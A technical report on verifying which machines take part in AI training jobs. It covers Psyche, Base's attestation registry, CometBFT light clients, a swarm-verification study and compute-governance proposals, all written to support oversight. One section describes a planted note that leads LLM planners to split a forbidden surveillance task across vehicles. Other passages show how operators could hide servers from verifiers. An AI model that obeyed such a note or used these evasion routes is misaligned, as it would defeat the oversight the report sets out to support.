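Nous Research, a developer of open AI models, released Psyche in May 2025. The machines of Psyche's participants can be in different data centres because they exchange very little data. Psyche's training method, *DisTrO*, compresses what they send by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, according to Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* (January 2025).

The coordinator runs on the Solana blockchain. It stores the participant list, moves the job from phase to phase and supplies the random numbers that determine which participants train on which data. The machines send training results directly to each other without putting them on the blockchain.

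Psyche uses "epoch" for a fixed number of training steps, such as 500. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes the phases:

1. Waiting for members. The coordinator waits until a minimum number of clients, the machines that train, have connected.
2. Warm-up. The clients download the model from a public website or in pieces from each other. If too many disconnect, the job goes back to waiting.
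3. Training. The coordinator publishes a random seed, which determines each client's share of the data. The clients compute their results and send them to each other.
4. Witnessing. A few clients, the witnesses, report to the coordinator whose results they received.
5. Cooldown. After the last step of the epoch, some clients save a checkpoint and the job returns to the first phase.

Training and witnessing repeat at every step. Clients start the next step while still sharing results from the last one, so the witnesses' report on a step arrives one step late. The job enters cooldown early if the number of clients falls below the minimum or too few witnesses report.

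Each report is a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions turn each result into positions in the row, and the witness sets the bits at those positions to 1. If any of a result's bits is still 0, the witness never recorded that result. If all are 1, the witness probably recorded it, but other results may have set the same bits. For example, a filter with 240 bits, seven hash functions and 24 recorded results would wrongly show a missing result as present about 0.8% of the time. Nous Research accepts these errors to keep the reports small. The errors always favour the client, so a client that sent nothing can occasionally pass as having sent its work.

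### Joining at the boundary, leaving at any time

Clients join only at an epoch boundary, but they can crash at any step. A client that stops receiving data from another sends the coordinator a health check. After enough negative reports, the coordinator removes the silent client, and others train on its data. The coordinator is a smart contract and cannot contact a machine itself, so each removal depends on what the other clients report.

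A Psyche epoch can therefore contain several membership epochs. If 24 clients start a 500-step epoch and the coordinator removes one at step 180 and another at step 350, the epoch has three successive views, with 24, 23 and 22 clients. Any replacement cannot join until the epoch ends at step 500.

Under this rule, the list can only shrink during an epoch, so an outside verifier could collect evidence from every newcomer during warm-up and then record only departures until the epoch ends.

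Waiting for an epoch boundary suits participants who come and go by choice. LambdaClass, a company that works on Psyche, says in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* that the boundaries reduce the cost of contributing because machines can leave for other work. In a cluster like Meta's, waiting would leave the job short of replicas. At 20 seconds a step, an epoch of 500 steps takes 2 hours and 47 minutes. If each of 12 replicas failed at the rate that Salpekar and colleagues estimate and none could return before the boundary, only five or six would still be running at the end, and the job would have 70% of its replicas on average. Epochs of 50 steps would raise the average to 96%, but the job would pause for newcomers every 17 minutes. PyTorch's torchft avoids this tradeoff by forming a view at every step.

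Other internet-based training systems also let machines join partway through a run. In Pluralis' *startup sequence*, a newcomer downloads a recent copy of the model, may wait in a queue so that many machines don't arrive together, and then catches up with the current state. A full network rejects newcomers. Attesting a machine while it waits would add little or no delay.

### What Psyche's public record proves

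Anyone can look up Psyche's transactions on Solana to see which participants the coordinator listed and in what order it changed the list. Nous Research cannot alter the transactions later. This makes the record stronger evidence than PyTorch's logs.

The entries contain little information about hardware. Psyche identifies each client by a NodeId, a 32-byte public key that the client generates for itself. Other clients can check that it holds the matching private key, so they know they are dealing with the same key holder as before, but nothing ties the key to a chip. In the four-server example, the owner could copy server C's key to server E, and the public record would show no change of membership. The owner could also give one server two keys so that it looks like two participants.

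A single entry in the public list can also stand for several chips. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that 24 nodes trained a model with 36 billion parameters at 144,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, or 6,000 per node. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so each node performed about 1,300 trillion operations a second. An NVIDIA H100 can do at most about 1,000 trillion at the precision common in training. Each node therefore probably had several GPUs, and the list would not show how many.

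After Psyche's first test, a model with 40 billion parameters, Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* announced several training runs in parallel. Hermes 4.3 was the first production model the company post-trained (trained further after the initial stage) entirely on the network. Nous Research also trained the same model in the usual centralised way, and the Psyche version did better on a set of tests. In July 2026, Hermes 4.3 was still the model that the release list in Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* described as trained on Psyche.

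At the end of July 2026, Nous Research still described a practical method for checking that participants did their work as "an open problem". Its approach is to give two clients the same data and compare their results, but honest clients rarely produce identical numbers. Rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations, and the compression depends on each client's copy of the model, which differs slightly from the others.

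Nous Research therefore measures similarity in several ways. One is the Jaccard index, the share of elements that two results have in common. If one client selects elements 2, 5 and 9 and another selects 2, 5 and 7, they share two of the four distinct elements, so the index is 0.5. An attacker could shuffle the elements without changing this index, so the company also counts the positions that differ (the Hamming distance) and adds up the differences in value (the Manhattan distance). Setting the limits is hard because strict ones would reject honest work and loose ones would let an attacker push the model in a chosen direction through many small errors.

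*SENTINEL* (2026), which concerns training split into pipeline stages, reports that giving every worker a duplicate caught all the attacks tested but halved the network's throughput.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a check that requires less computation, used for a 72-billion-parameter model whose training was open to anyone. A validator tests each participant's update on a small sample of the data assigned to that participant and a small sample of other data. If the participant trained on the assigned data, the update should improve the model more on that data than on the other sample. The validator uses this and other checks to choose whose updates to include in each round. There are always slightly more active participants than the round needs, so a replacement is ready when one drops out. A good score is evidence only that a participant did useful work, and doesn't show what hardware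 they used.

### Base's registry of attested keys

Base, a blockchain that settles its transactions on Ethereum, a larger blockchain, keeps a public list of keys with hardware evidence behind them. The keys belong to AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated environments on Amazon's servers. Amazon signs the evidence of what software an enclave runs. Base's *Registrar* describes how a key gets onto the list:

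1. A program called the registrar finds Base's running machines and requests evidence from each enclave. The evidence includes the enclave's public key.
2. The registrar checks that the certificates lead back to Amazon's root certificate.
3. A smart contract on Ethereum checks the signatures again and rejects evidence that is 60 minutes old or older.
4. The contract stores an address derived from the key, together with a hash of the software measurement.

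A listed key therefore belonged to an enclave running known software shortly before registration, which is much more than a Psyche NodeId establishes. Base decides separately which software to accept. It can register machines running the next version in advance, but another contract rejects their signatures until Base activates that version. A training operator could do the same with standbys, registering them with new code before the step when it takes effect.

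The registrar's nonce is unusual because anyone can predict it. It is a hash of a fixed label, the registry's address and the enclave key's address. This ties the evidence to one registry and one key, but only Amazon's timestamp shows that the evidence is recent. The contract checks the timestamp but leaves checking the nonce to the registrar.

Base's record of departures is weaker. The registrar removes keys that belong to no active machine and have no registration in progress. If it cannot determine the state of even one machine, it postpones all removals so that a temporary fault does not delete healthy members. A key can therefore stay on the list after its machine has gone. If Amazon's certificate expires or Base revokes the certificate, the key also stays until someone removes it separately. Removing a key deletes its software hash from the current list, but the old transaction remains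 in the blockchain's history.

Only the registry's owner or manager can add a key, so the list may omit a machine. This matters little for Base, because the contracts reject signatures from unlisted keys, but a training job lacks that safeguard.

Registering every server this way would also take many transactions. Once the contract has stored Amazon's higher-level certificates, a new enclave usually needs two transactions to register. If all 1,024 servers in a returning Meta replica registered new keys 80 times a day, they would need about 164,000 transactions a day, or nearly two a second. Publishing one hash for each view would take only 160 a day.

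### Following a ledger whose signers change

A verifier who relies on a ledger also needs to know who may sign it, and those signers can change. CometBFT (formerly Tendermint), the software that many blockchains in the Cosmos network use to agree on new blocks, has a method for handling this. Computers called validators vote on each block, and a validator's voting power usually depends on a deposit it has locked up. Validators come and go, so a verifier may no longer be able to rely on a signature from one that was trustworthy last month.

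A light client is a program that follows the blockchain without downloading all of it. It reads only the headers, which are short summaries of the blocks. Each header contains a hash of the validator set for the next block.

In sequential checking, a client that trusts block 100 obtains block 101's header, validator set and signatures. It checks that the set matches the hash in header 100 and that validators with more than two-thirds of the voting power signed. It can then use the hash in header 101 to check the set for block 102. The method would apply directly to a view chain in which each record names the parties who may sign the next one.

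Checking a million headers this way is slow, so a client can also skip ahead. It accepts a much later header if:

- the header it already trusts is recent enough, meaning within the trusting period;
- the signers of the later header hold more than one-third of the voting power in the trusted set;
- those signers also hold more than two-thirds of the voting power in the later header's own set.

CometBFT's *Data Structures* requires the two-thirds majority for any valid block. The one-third rule follows from Cosmos's assumption that validators with more than two-thirds of the trusted set's voting power behave correctly throughout the trusting period. Dishonest validators then hold less than one-third, so a group with more than one-third must include at least one honest validator, as Tendermint's *Light Client Verification* explains. An honest validator would not sign a block from a false history.

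### A jump across 70 replacements

Suppose a blockchain has 100 validators with equal voting power. A client trusts block 100 and has to check block 1,100. Over those 1,000 blocks, new validators have replaced 70 of the original 100 at a steady rate. Ninety validators sign each block. The client needs signatures from at least 34 members of the set it trusts and at least 67 of the new set.

| Jump | Signatures from the trusted set | Signatures from the new set | Result |
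|---|---|---|---|
| Block 100 to 1,100 | 30 at most | 90 | Rejected |
| Block 100 to 600 | 55 at least | 90 | Accepted |
| Block 600 to 1,100 | 55 at least | 90 | Accepted |

The direct jump fails because only 30 original validators remain, and even if all of them signed, the client could not rule out that they were all dishonest. It therefore tries block 600, halfway along, where 35 of the original validators have left and 65 remain. Even if the ten validators who did not sign were all original members, 55 of the signatures come from the trusted set, so the client trusts block 600 and its validator set. Of that set, 65 validators are still present at block 1,100, so the client can accept that block too, after two checks instead of 1,000.

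The halfway jump could have failed with fewer signatures. If only 67 validators had signed block 600, all 35 newcomers might have been among them, leaving just 32 from the trusted set. The client would then have tried an earlier block. If a jump spans 33 or fewer replacements, the overlap is always large enough, because at least 34 of any 67 signatures must come from the old set.

The client needs to store very little between checks. A Cosmos blockchain that follows another stores the hash of the next validator set, the header's time and a hash for checking the other blockchain's data. The full validator list can come from an untrusted source, because the client can check it against the stored validator-set hash.

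### The trusting period and the first header

An example Tendermint configuration sets the trusting period to 21 days. The period has to be limited because validators who leave eventually get their deposits back, and could then use their old keys to sign a false history with no deposit left to lose. A client that has been offline for longer than the trusting period has to get a new trusted header from another source.

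A light client faces the same problem when it first starts. Cosmos' *light client* suggests asking several full nodes, computers that hold the whole blockchain, and comparing their hashes, but calls the result only "semi-trusted". The client also cannot prove its first header correct by checking backwards, since a dishonest node could keep it busy with a long series of false blocks. Cosmos therefore concludes that the initial header "must be trusted as is."

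For a training cluster, the first membership view would be the equivalent of this header. At the start, a verifier could inspect the machines in person or collect evidence from all of them. Either would take a lot of work, but only once per job.

### Catching a split history

Valid signatures do not rule out a second, conflicting history. A light client therefore gets its headers from one node, the primary, and compares them with headers from other nodes, called secondaries or witnesses. These are unrelated to Psyche's witnesses. If two nodes supply different headers for the same block number, that alone does not prove a split, because one header may be invalid. The client has to verify both, starting from a header that all sides accept.

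If both headers pass, validators have broken the rules. Suppose the same 100 validators appear in both headers. Each header has at least 67 signatures, so at least 34 validators signed both. The two headers together identify them, and the blockchain can take away part of their deposits. The client can detect the conflict only if it reaches at least one secondary with the other history. An attacker who controls every node the client can reach can show it a single false history, and the client will see no conflict.

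### When one operator owns every member

In a training cluster, the servers could act as the validators. Each server would sign the next membership view, and a verifier would accept that view if enough servers from the old one had signed it. The overlap between the two views would nearly always be large. With 12,500 servers and 80 random replacements a day, one-third of the original servers would remain after about 170 days, assuming no replaced server came back.

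But the overlap would not show that the list was accurate. The one-third rule relies on validators having different owners, most of whom follow the rules, but an AI company owns all its servers. If it wanted to hide server F, it could have A, B, D and E sign a view that omits F. The overlap with the previous view would be complete and every signature would be valid. The verifier would learn that the same key holders were still present, but not whether other servers were training.

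Protected hardware could make the signatures stronger evidence. If each server kept its key in a protected environment, and approved software there signed only views that matched the server's own network connections, the operator could not simply make it sign a false one. The verifier would then depend on the chip's security instead of the owner's honesty. Requiring signatures from many servers would add less protection than it does on a blockchain, because thousands of servers often use the same type of chip, and someone who found a flaw in one could probably attack them all.

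The trusting period would need a different justification too, since servers have no deposits to lose. A verifier might base its length on how quickly researchers find flaws in the hardware, and ask every server for new evidence when it ends.

Comparing sources carries over better because it does not depend on honest servers. Two verifiers could exchange the hashes of the latest views they had each received. If the hashes for the same view number differed, the operator would have shown them different histories, and the signed records (or CCF's receipts) would prove it. The operator could also publish each new hash on a public blockchain, where every verifier would see the same one.

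Digital time-stamping services used newspapers for the same purpose. *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping* (Maniatis, Giuli and Baker, 2001) describes services that linked documents by hashes every second but published a hash only about once a week. A dishonest service could therefore change a document's apparent date by up to a week. Similarly, an operator who published a hash every hour could rewrite only the last hour of the view chain, or about seven views at Meta's failure rate. Publication would not stop the operator from leaving F out of the list in the first place.

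Maniatis and colleagues designed Prokopius so that records would outlast the organisations that kept them. It spreads the record-keeping service over independent organisations and preserves trust in it even after all the original ones have left. In simulations with 148 nodes, agreeing on one set of records could take a couple of days, which is far too long for views that last nine minutes.

A smaller group could sign much faster. Suppose seven independent organisations, such as regulators from several countries and a chip maker, signed each view. Five signatures would be more than two-thirds, and the rule would tolerate two dishonest members. A verifier could follow changes to the group as a light client does, accepting a new group when at least three members of the old one had signed it. The one-third rule would then apply to organisations with different owners, as its designers intended.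 These organisations would still need their own evidence of which machines were training, or they would only be countersigning the operator's list.

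## A robot-swarm experiment: telling a departed member from a silenced one

Outside organisations that sign a list of machines still have to decide how to interpret silence from a listed machine. It may have left the job, or it may still be training while someone blocks its messages. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with a simulated swarm of robots. They proved that a verifier cannot distinguish the two cases by checking which members are reachable. They instead treat each arrival and departure as evidence that has to reach the verifier like any other.

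### Why a verifier must sometimes answer "unknown"

The swarm comes from an earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026). It consists of three aircraft and one ground vehicle on a surveillance mission, each with a language model that plans its tasks. The mission rules forbid the swarm to compile a full profile of a protected site (coordinates, images, communications data and access routes) without approval. An attacker plants a note that leads the planners to split the job so that each vehicle collects one of the four parts. No vehicle breaks a rule by itself, so a verifier can detect the violation only by combining all four reports.

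The attacker can also block, delay or reorder the reports, but cannot forge or alter them. Any report that arrives is therefore true, and the four together prove a violation. A missing report proves nothing, because the vehicle may have had nothing to send.

Kekatos and colleagues define three properties that a verifier would ideally have:

- A sound verifier never gives a false all-clear and never reports a violation that did not happen.
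- A decisive verifier never answers "unknown".
- An available verifier answers by every deadline.

They prove that no verifier can have all three when a violation involves events at more than one node (here, a vehicle). The proof compares two possible missions:

1. All four vehicles collect their parts, and the attacker blocks the ground vehicle's report. The swarm has broken the rule.
2. The three aircraft collect their parts, and the ground vehicle collects nothing. The swarm has not broken the rule.

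At the deadline, the verifier holds the same three reports in both missions, so it has to give the same answer in both. "Violation" is wrong in the second mission and "no violation" is wrong in the first. "Unknown" is correct but not decisive, and waiting for more reports would miss the deadline.

The proof assumes that a message can take any length of time to arrive. If every message always arrived within ten seconds, eleven seconds of silence would show that the vehicle had sent nothing. But nobody can guarantee that limit when an attacker can jam a radio or an operator can unplug a cable.

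The researchers did three runs with three violations each. One run had no faults, one had a blocked report and one had a jammed vehicle. A simple central monitor, which used whatever reports it had, wrongly reported no violation in three of the nine cases. The researchers' protocol detected six violations and returned "unknown" for the other three.

### The same silence after two different events

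Membership matters when a question concerns the whole group, such as whether every member did something or whether at least 90% did. In the example that Kekatos and colleagues use, each node watches one sector, and the rule is that the swarm must observe every sector. One node then goes quiet. There are two possible explanations:

- The node left before the observation period and no other node took over its sector. The sector went unobserved, so the swarm broke the rule.
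- The node is still a member and observed its sector, but the attacker blocked its report. The swarm kept the rule.

The verifier has the same reports from the other nodes in both cases. Even a perfect detector of which nodes can reach the verifier would not help, because the quiet node cannot reach it in either case. A sound verifier must therefore answer "unknown" both times, even though in the first case the departure has already settled the question and no evidence is missing.

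The remedy is a leave record, sent over the same protected and numbered channel as the other evidence. The record includes the departing node's sequence number, so the verifier can check that it has everything the node reported before leaving. If a node stops reporting without a leave record, the verifier treats its reports as missing.

To test this, the researchers ran six missions with four sectors and one node per sector. In three missions a node left, and in the other three the attacker silenced a node that was still observing its sector. The verifier had to answer at regular intervals, called ticks. The researchers compared three ways of treating membership:

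| Verifier's rule | False all-clears | Ticks unresolved although the answer was knowable | Ticks decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence means that the node has left | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Silence means that the node is still a member | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Departures arrive as evidence | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The first rule failed at every scored tick of the three missions in which a node left. The verifier stopped expecting reports from the departed node and so overlooked an unwatched sector. Under the second rule, the verifier gave no false all-clears, but it never resolved a question that the departure had settled. With leave records, the verifier found the unwatched sector every time and still answered "unknown" when the attacker had silenced a node. The pattern was the same in missions with two or three departures.

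### Sequence numbers and the evidence frontier

A leave record helps only if the verifier can notice when one goes missing, so each node numbers its own messages. If the verifier holds messages 1 to 7 and message 9, then message 8 exists and has not arrived. This check never flags a message that the node did not send, although message 8 may just be late.

The verifier cannot detect the loss of a node's last message from sequence numbers alone, because no later number follows it. Each node therefore regularly sends a beacon, a short message with the time and the node's highest sequence number so far. If the beacon contains the number 9 and the verifier holds only eight messages, one is missing. If no beacon arrives before a timeout, the verifier marks the node as unavailable.

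Beacons took up 24 of the 364 bytes that each node sent per interval. When the researchers left them out, the verifier gave 25 false all-clears in 72 ticks. It gave none when the nodes sent beacons, even if they sent nothing else, but with beacons alone it could never detect a violation.

There is still a short period when a node has gone silent but the timeout has not expired. During this time the verifier would wrongly count the node as up to date. Kekatos and colleagues solve this by limiting each answer to the evidence frontier, the latest time up to which the verifier has complete evidence from every node. Suppose that at 12:20:50 the verifier has complete evidence from four nodes up to these times:

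- A: 12:20:45
- B: 12:20:40
- C: 12:19:50
- D: 12:20:45

The frontier is 12:19:50, the earliest of the four. The verifier can give a definite answer for the period up to then, but not for the last minute. If C stays silent, the frontier stops and the answer becomes increasingly out of date. With a leave record from C, the verifier could stop waiting for C and the frontier could advance.

### What disappears with a coordinator

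The robots send their reports to a nearby coordinator, which forwards them to the verifier. Kekatos and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker destroys a coordinator and the reports it has not yet forwarded, and found that the result depends on who numbers the reports.

Suppose the coordinator numbers ten reports, forwards six and is then lost, and its successor starts a new sequence. The verifier receives two unbroken sequences, with no sign that the other four reports existed. In the experiment, the resulting false all-clear could last 22 ticks, until the end of the mission.

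If each node numbers its own reports, the loss becomes visible when an affected node next sends a message. This shortened the false all-clear to 7 ticks. Also limiting answers to the evidence frontier eliminated the false all-clear in all six runs, but the answers were on average 4.3 ticks out of date. The researchers then repeated the test with real messaging software and killed the coordinator's process. The frontier version again gave no false all-clears, while the others gave them in four to six of the six runs.

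Even after a loss is detected, the reports can be recovered only if the nodes still have copies. The verifier reached a final answer about the affected period in all six runs when nodes kept their copies until the verifier confirmed receipt, but never when they deleted them as soon as the coordinator confirmed receipt. The successor coordinator announces the period for which it has no records, and the verifier answers "unknown" for that period until the nodes have resent their reports.

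### How earlier protocols treated silent devices

Earlier research on swarm attestation had dealt with silent devices, but mostly without tracking departures. *PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) presents a protocol for devices that move around and often lose contact, such as drones. Each device checks its own software and stores the result as two bits, 10 for healthy or 00 for compromised. It also keeps two bits for every other device, initially set to 11 for unknown.

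Devices broadcast their lists and merge them with bitwise AND, which gives 1 only where both bits are 1. Any actual result therefore replaces an unknown, which is coded 11. In a swarm of three devices, A starts with 10 11 11 and B with 11 10 11. After they exchange lists, both have 10 10 11. The third device, C, has not been in contact, so its entry remains unknown. A verifier can get the whole list from any healthy device.

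PADS measures progress as coverage, the share of reachable devices whose results have spread through the swarm. In simulations with 8,196 devices, 95% of the devices held results for 95% of the reachable ones in less than 70 seconds on average. Unreachable devices don't lower coverage, so if 10 devices out of 100 are unreachable, a device with 90% coverage holds results for 81 and none for the other 19.

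"Unknown" is the correct status for a silent device, but PADS has no way to update it if the device has left for good. The protocol starts with a fixed set of devices, and Ambrosin and colleagues left joining and leaving to future work. In a training cluster, every server that the operator replaced would stay on the list as unknown. At 80 replacements a day, the list would have 560 such entries after a week.

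Other protocols treat silence as evidence. In DARPA, a protocol from 2016, devices exchange regular heartbeats with their neighbours, and if a heartbeat does not arrive in time, the neighbour reports the device to the verifier (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, *ESAU*, 2026). According to Ahmadi and colleagues, the reasoning is that an attacker has to take a device offline for some time to tamper with it. In a training cluster, this rule would treat routine repairs as attacks, since a failed replica at Meta is offline for about 10 minutes. In another protocol, EAPA, the verifier deletes suspicious absent devices from its map of the swarm, so later checks do not cover them. The same kind of mistake produced the 24 false all-clears.

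Frolikov, Prapty and Kim (2025), in *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)*, still assume that a network stays connected and nearly unchanged during a check. Their design can use heartbeats to find devices that someone has switched off, damaged or removed, but a missing heartbeat does not show which of these happened.

### Applying the result to accelerators

For a training cluster, a comparable question is whether enough of the job's servers have recently proved that they run approved software. Suppose a verifier requires this proof from 95% of the members. In the layout that Meta tested, a job has 12 replicas with 1,024 servers each. Eleven replicas pass the check and the twelfth is silent. If the twelfth has left the job, 100% of the members have passed, but if it is still training, only 91.7% have. The verifier needs a record of the view change, because neither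 the evidence from the other 11 replicas nor an attempt to contact the silent one can show whether it has left.

In the swarm experiment, the departure caused the violation by leaving a sector unwatched. In a cluster, most departures are innocent, and the worry is a server that keeps training out of sight. But in both, treating a silent member as departed is dangerous because the verifier then stops checking that member.

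A view chain numbers its records, so a verifier would notice one missing from the middle, but the end of the chain has the same weakness as a node's last message. A verifier whose latest record is 41 cannot tell whether the membership is unchanged or the operator is withholding record 42. The signer should therefore also send beacons between view changes, each confirming that the latest view is still current at a given training step. One beacon a minute would add 1,440 short messages a day to roughly 160 view records. The verifier could then certify the membership up to a given step, which is the equivalent of the evidence frontier.

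Beacons from individual servers would also use little bandwidth. If 12,500 servers sent 24 bytes each, one round would take 300 kilobytes. A round at every 20-second step would add up to about 1.3 gigabytes a day, not counting signatures.

The lost-coordinator experiment suggests a weakness in relying on torchft's quorum_id, because the Lighthouse assigns it. If a Lighthouse failed with records unsent and its replacement started a new sequence, a verifier could miss several views without noticing. To prevent this, each server could number its own signed statements about the views it has joined and keep them until the verifier confirms receipt. These statements could also expose an operator who restored a CCF ledger from an old copy to remove a view record, as long as the operator could not alter the servers' software.

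Crashes are harder to handle because a crashed server cannot send a leave record. Si and colleagues describe a coordinator at Meta that detects such failures, so the coordinator would have to write the record instead. The surviving servers could add signed statements that they no longer exchange gradients with the missing server. These statements would be good evidence that the server has left this job, but they would not show what it does next.

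An honest operator can often supply more detail. Meta's diagnostic tool shows whether a GPU failed to join a communication step or joined and then got stuck. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures that made jobs hang, the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. A leave record could include a hash of the tool's data. Sometimes, though, the initial evidence is little more than silence. Meta listed 61 of 678 interruptions only as timeouts in the communication software.

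### When the operator controls the nodes and the coordinator

Kekatos and colleagues tested each membership rule on only six missions, using a swarm of four simulated platforms and simulated message timing. A speed test with 1,000 nodes also used artificial data. To establish the correct answers, they ran essentially the same checking code on the complete set of events. The tests therefore show whether missing messages mislead the verifier, but not whether the rules themselves are right. The small scale does not affect the impossibility proofs, which apply to groups of any size above one.

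The assumption that nodes do not lie is a more serious limit for AI training. The operator of a training cluster may control the servers, the coordinator and the network between them. The impossibility results still hold against such an operator, who can do everything the attacker can. But the remedy may fail, because an operator who writes the leave records can falsify them.

The earlier swarm paper includes one test with dishonest nodes. The swarm's total radio transmissions were limited to 900 bytes, but the vehicles transmitted 1,200 and reported only 800. A verifier that relied on their reports found nothing wrong. When Kekatos and colleagues added an independent radio sensor, it measured the true total and exposed the false reports. Jamming the sensor made the verifier return "unknown" instead of a false all-clear. The verifier could cope with lying vehicles only because it had a source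 of evidence that they did not control.

In a data centre, a power meter could be one such source. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) assumes that the operator controls the workload, the chips' clocks and their idle states, and that the verifier trusts only a meter outside the chip. Readings from such a meter would be stronger evidence than the power figures in NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, which come from the operator's own servers. A meter cannot confirm that the declared work ran, so the paper has to assume this separately.

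Attested software could also use a hardware key to sign the beacons and the leave records, but the key would have to stay secure against an operator who can open the machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a substantial but narrowing gap between the attestation that cloud companies use today and a version that could resist a state with physical access to the chips.

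## Proposals for verifying AI agreements: what they assume about cluster membership

Most proposals for checking large training runs from outside start from a list of the chips an operator owns, and they rarely call for a list of the chips in a particular job. In the four-server example, the ownership list contains A, B, C, D and E both before and after C fails. It therefore stays correct when E replaces C, but it can't show which four servers were training at 12:21.

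### Random inspections and an ownership list

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme that later proposals often build on. It has three parts:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip takes a snapshot of the model parameters in the chip's memory and stores a hash of it.
2. The operator keeps a training transcript for every job, with the data, settings and intermediate copies of the model. Every snapshot has to match a transcript.
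3. Governments track chips from the factory to their owners in a directory, and inspectors examine a random sample.

A snapshot that matches no transcript points to an undeclared job. A large job uses many chips, and inspectors need to find only one of them to detect the job.

Suppose an operator owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 3,800 of them for 30 days. That is enough for a training run of about 10^25 arithmetic operations if the chips never idle. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that trains for 30 days has a 95% chance (1 − e^(−3)) of saving at least one. A randomly chosen chip then has a 3.6% chance (0.038 × 0.95) of holding evidence. For a 90% chance of finding some, inspectors need to examine

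log(0.1) / log(1 − 0.036) = 63 chips

every 30 days, or about 770 a year.

Shavit's scheme doesn't require the verifier to know which chips trained together. A snapshot contains one piece of the model, and the verifier can't tell from it how many other pieces there were. Methods for confirming how an operator connected its chips are outside the paper's scope.

Machines can therefore join and leave as long as the directory is "kept up-to-date, e.g., when chips are resold or damaged". If an operator reports many chips "lost or destroyed beyond recognition", which Shavit considers rare, the verifier can open an investigation.

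Gradual losses are harder to police. At Meta's estimated 80 failures a day, an operator who wrote off one failed GPU in ten would remove eight a day from the directory, and 3,800 in less than 16 months. Inspectors would never sample those chips, even if they still worked. A verifier could prevent this by collecting every chip written off and checking its serial number, which inspectors can often read from the chip itself.

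### A list of chips inside the certificate

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. In each, the operator declares what its clusters did, and the verifier checks that the declarations are accurate and complete. If an agreement only caps how many chips a company owns, the verifier can ignore how the company uses them.

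The method based on chip security comes closest to cluster attestation. The chips sign a certificate of how they produced a model. An operator could try to cheat by adding chips that don't log what they do. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could demand proof from each other that they run the required software. Alternatively, the cluster's main processor could list every chip in the certificate, and "unauthorized chip additions or omissions could then be apparent".

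That is a fixed membership list. Their description of the certificates includes no procedure for handling a failed chip or the standby that replaces it. Under a strict reading, E's arrival at 12:20 would be an unauthorised addition and C's departure an omission.

The verifier also has to know that the operator has not hidden a certificate. Routine failures would weaken two of the suggested safeguards against this. One is to keep the certificates in the memory of chips that never lose power. But Meta's system reboots the whole replica after a failure, so each of its 12 replicas would reboot about every 3.6 hours and lose any certificates held in memory. The other is a counter in permanent storage, which would survive a reboot but not the loss of the chip.

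The other safeguard is to add up the computing time on all the certificates and compare it with the total available. In Baker and colleagues' example, the operator claims that its chips ran almost continuously. The 4.6% of GPU time that Meta's replicas would spend offline is equivalent to about 4,550 GPUs working around the clock, more than the 3,800 in the inspection example. This time would be awkward to use for a secret job because it would come in ten-minute stretches on different replicas, but the operator would still have to account for it in the certificates.

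In an appendix on reproducing a model's outputs, Baker and colleagues call hardware errors very rare, citing studies that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion device-hours. Failures that interrupt training are far more common. Salpekar and colleagues' estimate works out to one per 30,000 GPU-hours.

The personnel-based methods could help detect false departures. Technicians who maintain a data centre might notice that a supposedly failed server was still running, and could report it through a whistleblower programme.

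### Guarantee processors and the 2026 taxonomy

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would add a security processor to each AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this "guarantee processor" would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitor all instructions and data going to and from the chip. It would also encrypt and authenticate the chip's data.

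The engineering options include "encrypted cluster formation". Guarantee processors that encrypted all traffic between chips could enforce membership as the changing network keys described for a CCF ledger do, because a chip without the current key could not take part.

Repairs would also need a special procedure, because an enclosure that detects a break-in erases its secrets and may permanently disable the chip. A technician who opened it to replace a faulty part would risk triggering this response unless the operator and verifier had a way to authorise the repair.

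FlexHEG is at an early stage. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies the design as still needing research and development.

The same taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. None is a record of which machines belong to a job, and none of the descriptions covers a machine that fails during a run. The closest to such a record is a registry that would follow each chip "from fabrication to deployment to destruction", which the taxonomy rates as near-term. Cloud companies' billing records, which it rates as usable now, include chip-hours and network layout, but they don't cover a company that trains in its own data centre.

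### Certifying a larger pool

A certificate for a pool that includes the standbys would be strongest if the hardware enforced the pool's boundary. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a "fixed set" proposal by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. Chips could communicate at full speed only with preauthorised chips in the same group, and more slowly with all others. A related proposal would limit communication outside the group to 1 gigabyte per second. An undeclared server could then contribute little to a job that needs fast connections, whatever the operator recorded.

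How long a pool of spares lasts depends on how many failed machines return to service. Suppose the limit covered a whole cluster of 12,500 servers plus 500 spares, and one in ten of the 80 daily failures put a server permanently out of use. The spares would run out after about two months, and the verifier would then have to authorise more. Their 4,000 GPUs would cost $120 million at $30,000 each, the H100 price that Baker and colleagues use, although an operator would keep some spares anyway.

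A pool certificate does not show whether a machine is missing from the declared job. Server C could leave that job and join the spare servers in a secret one without crossing the pool's boundary.

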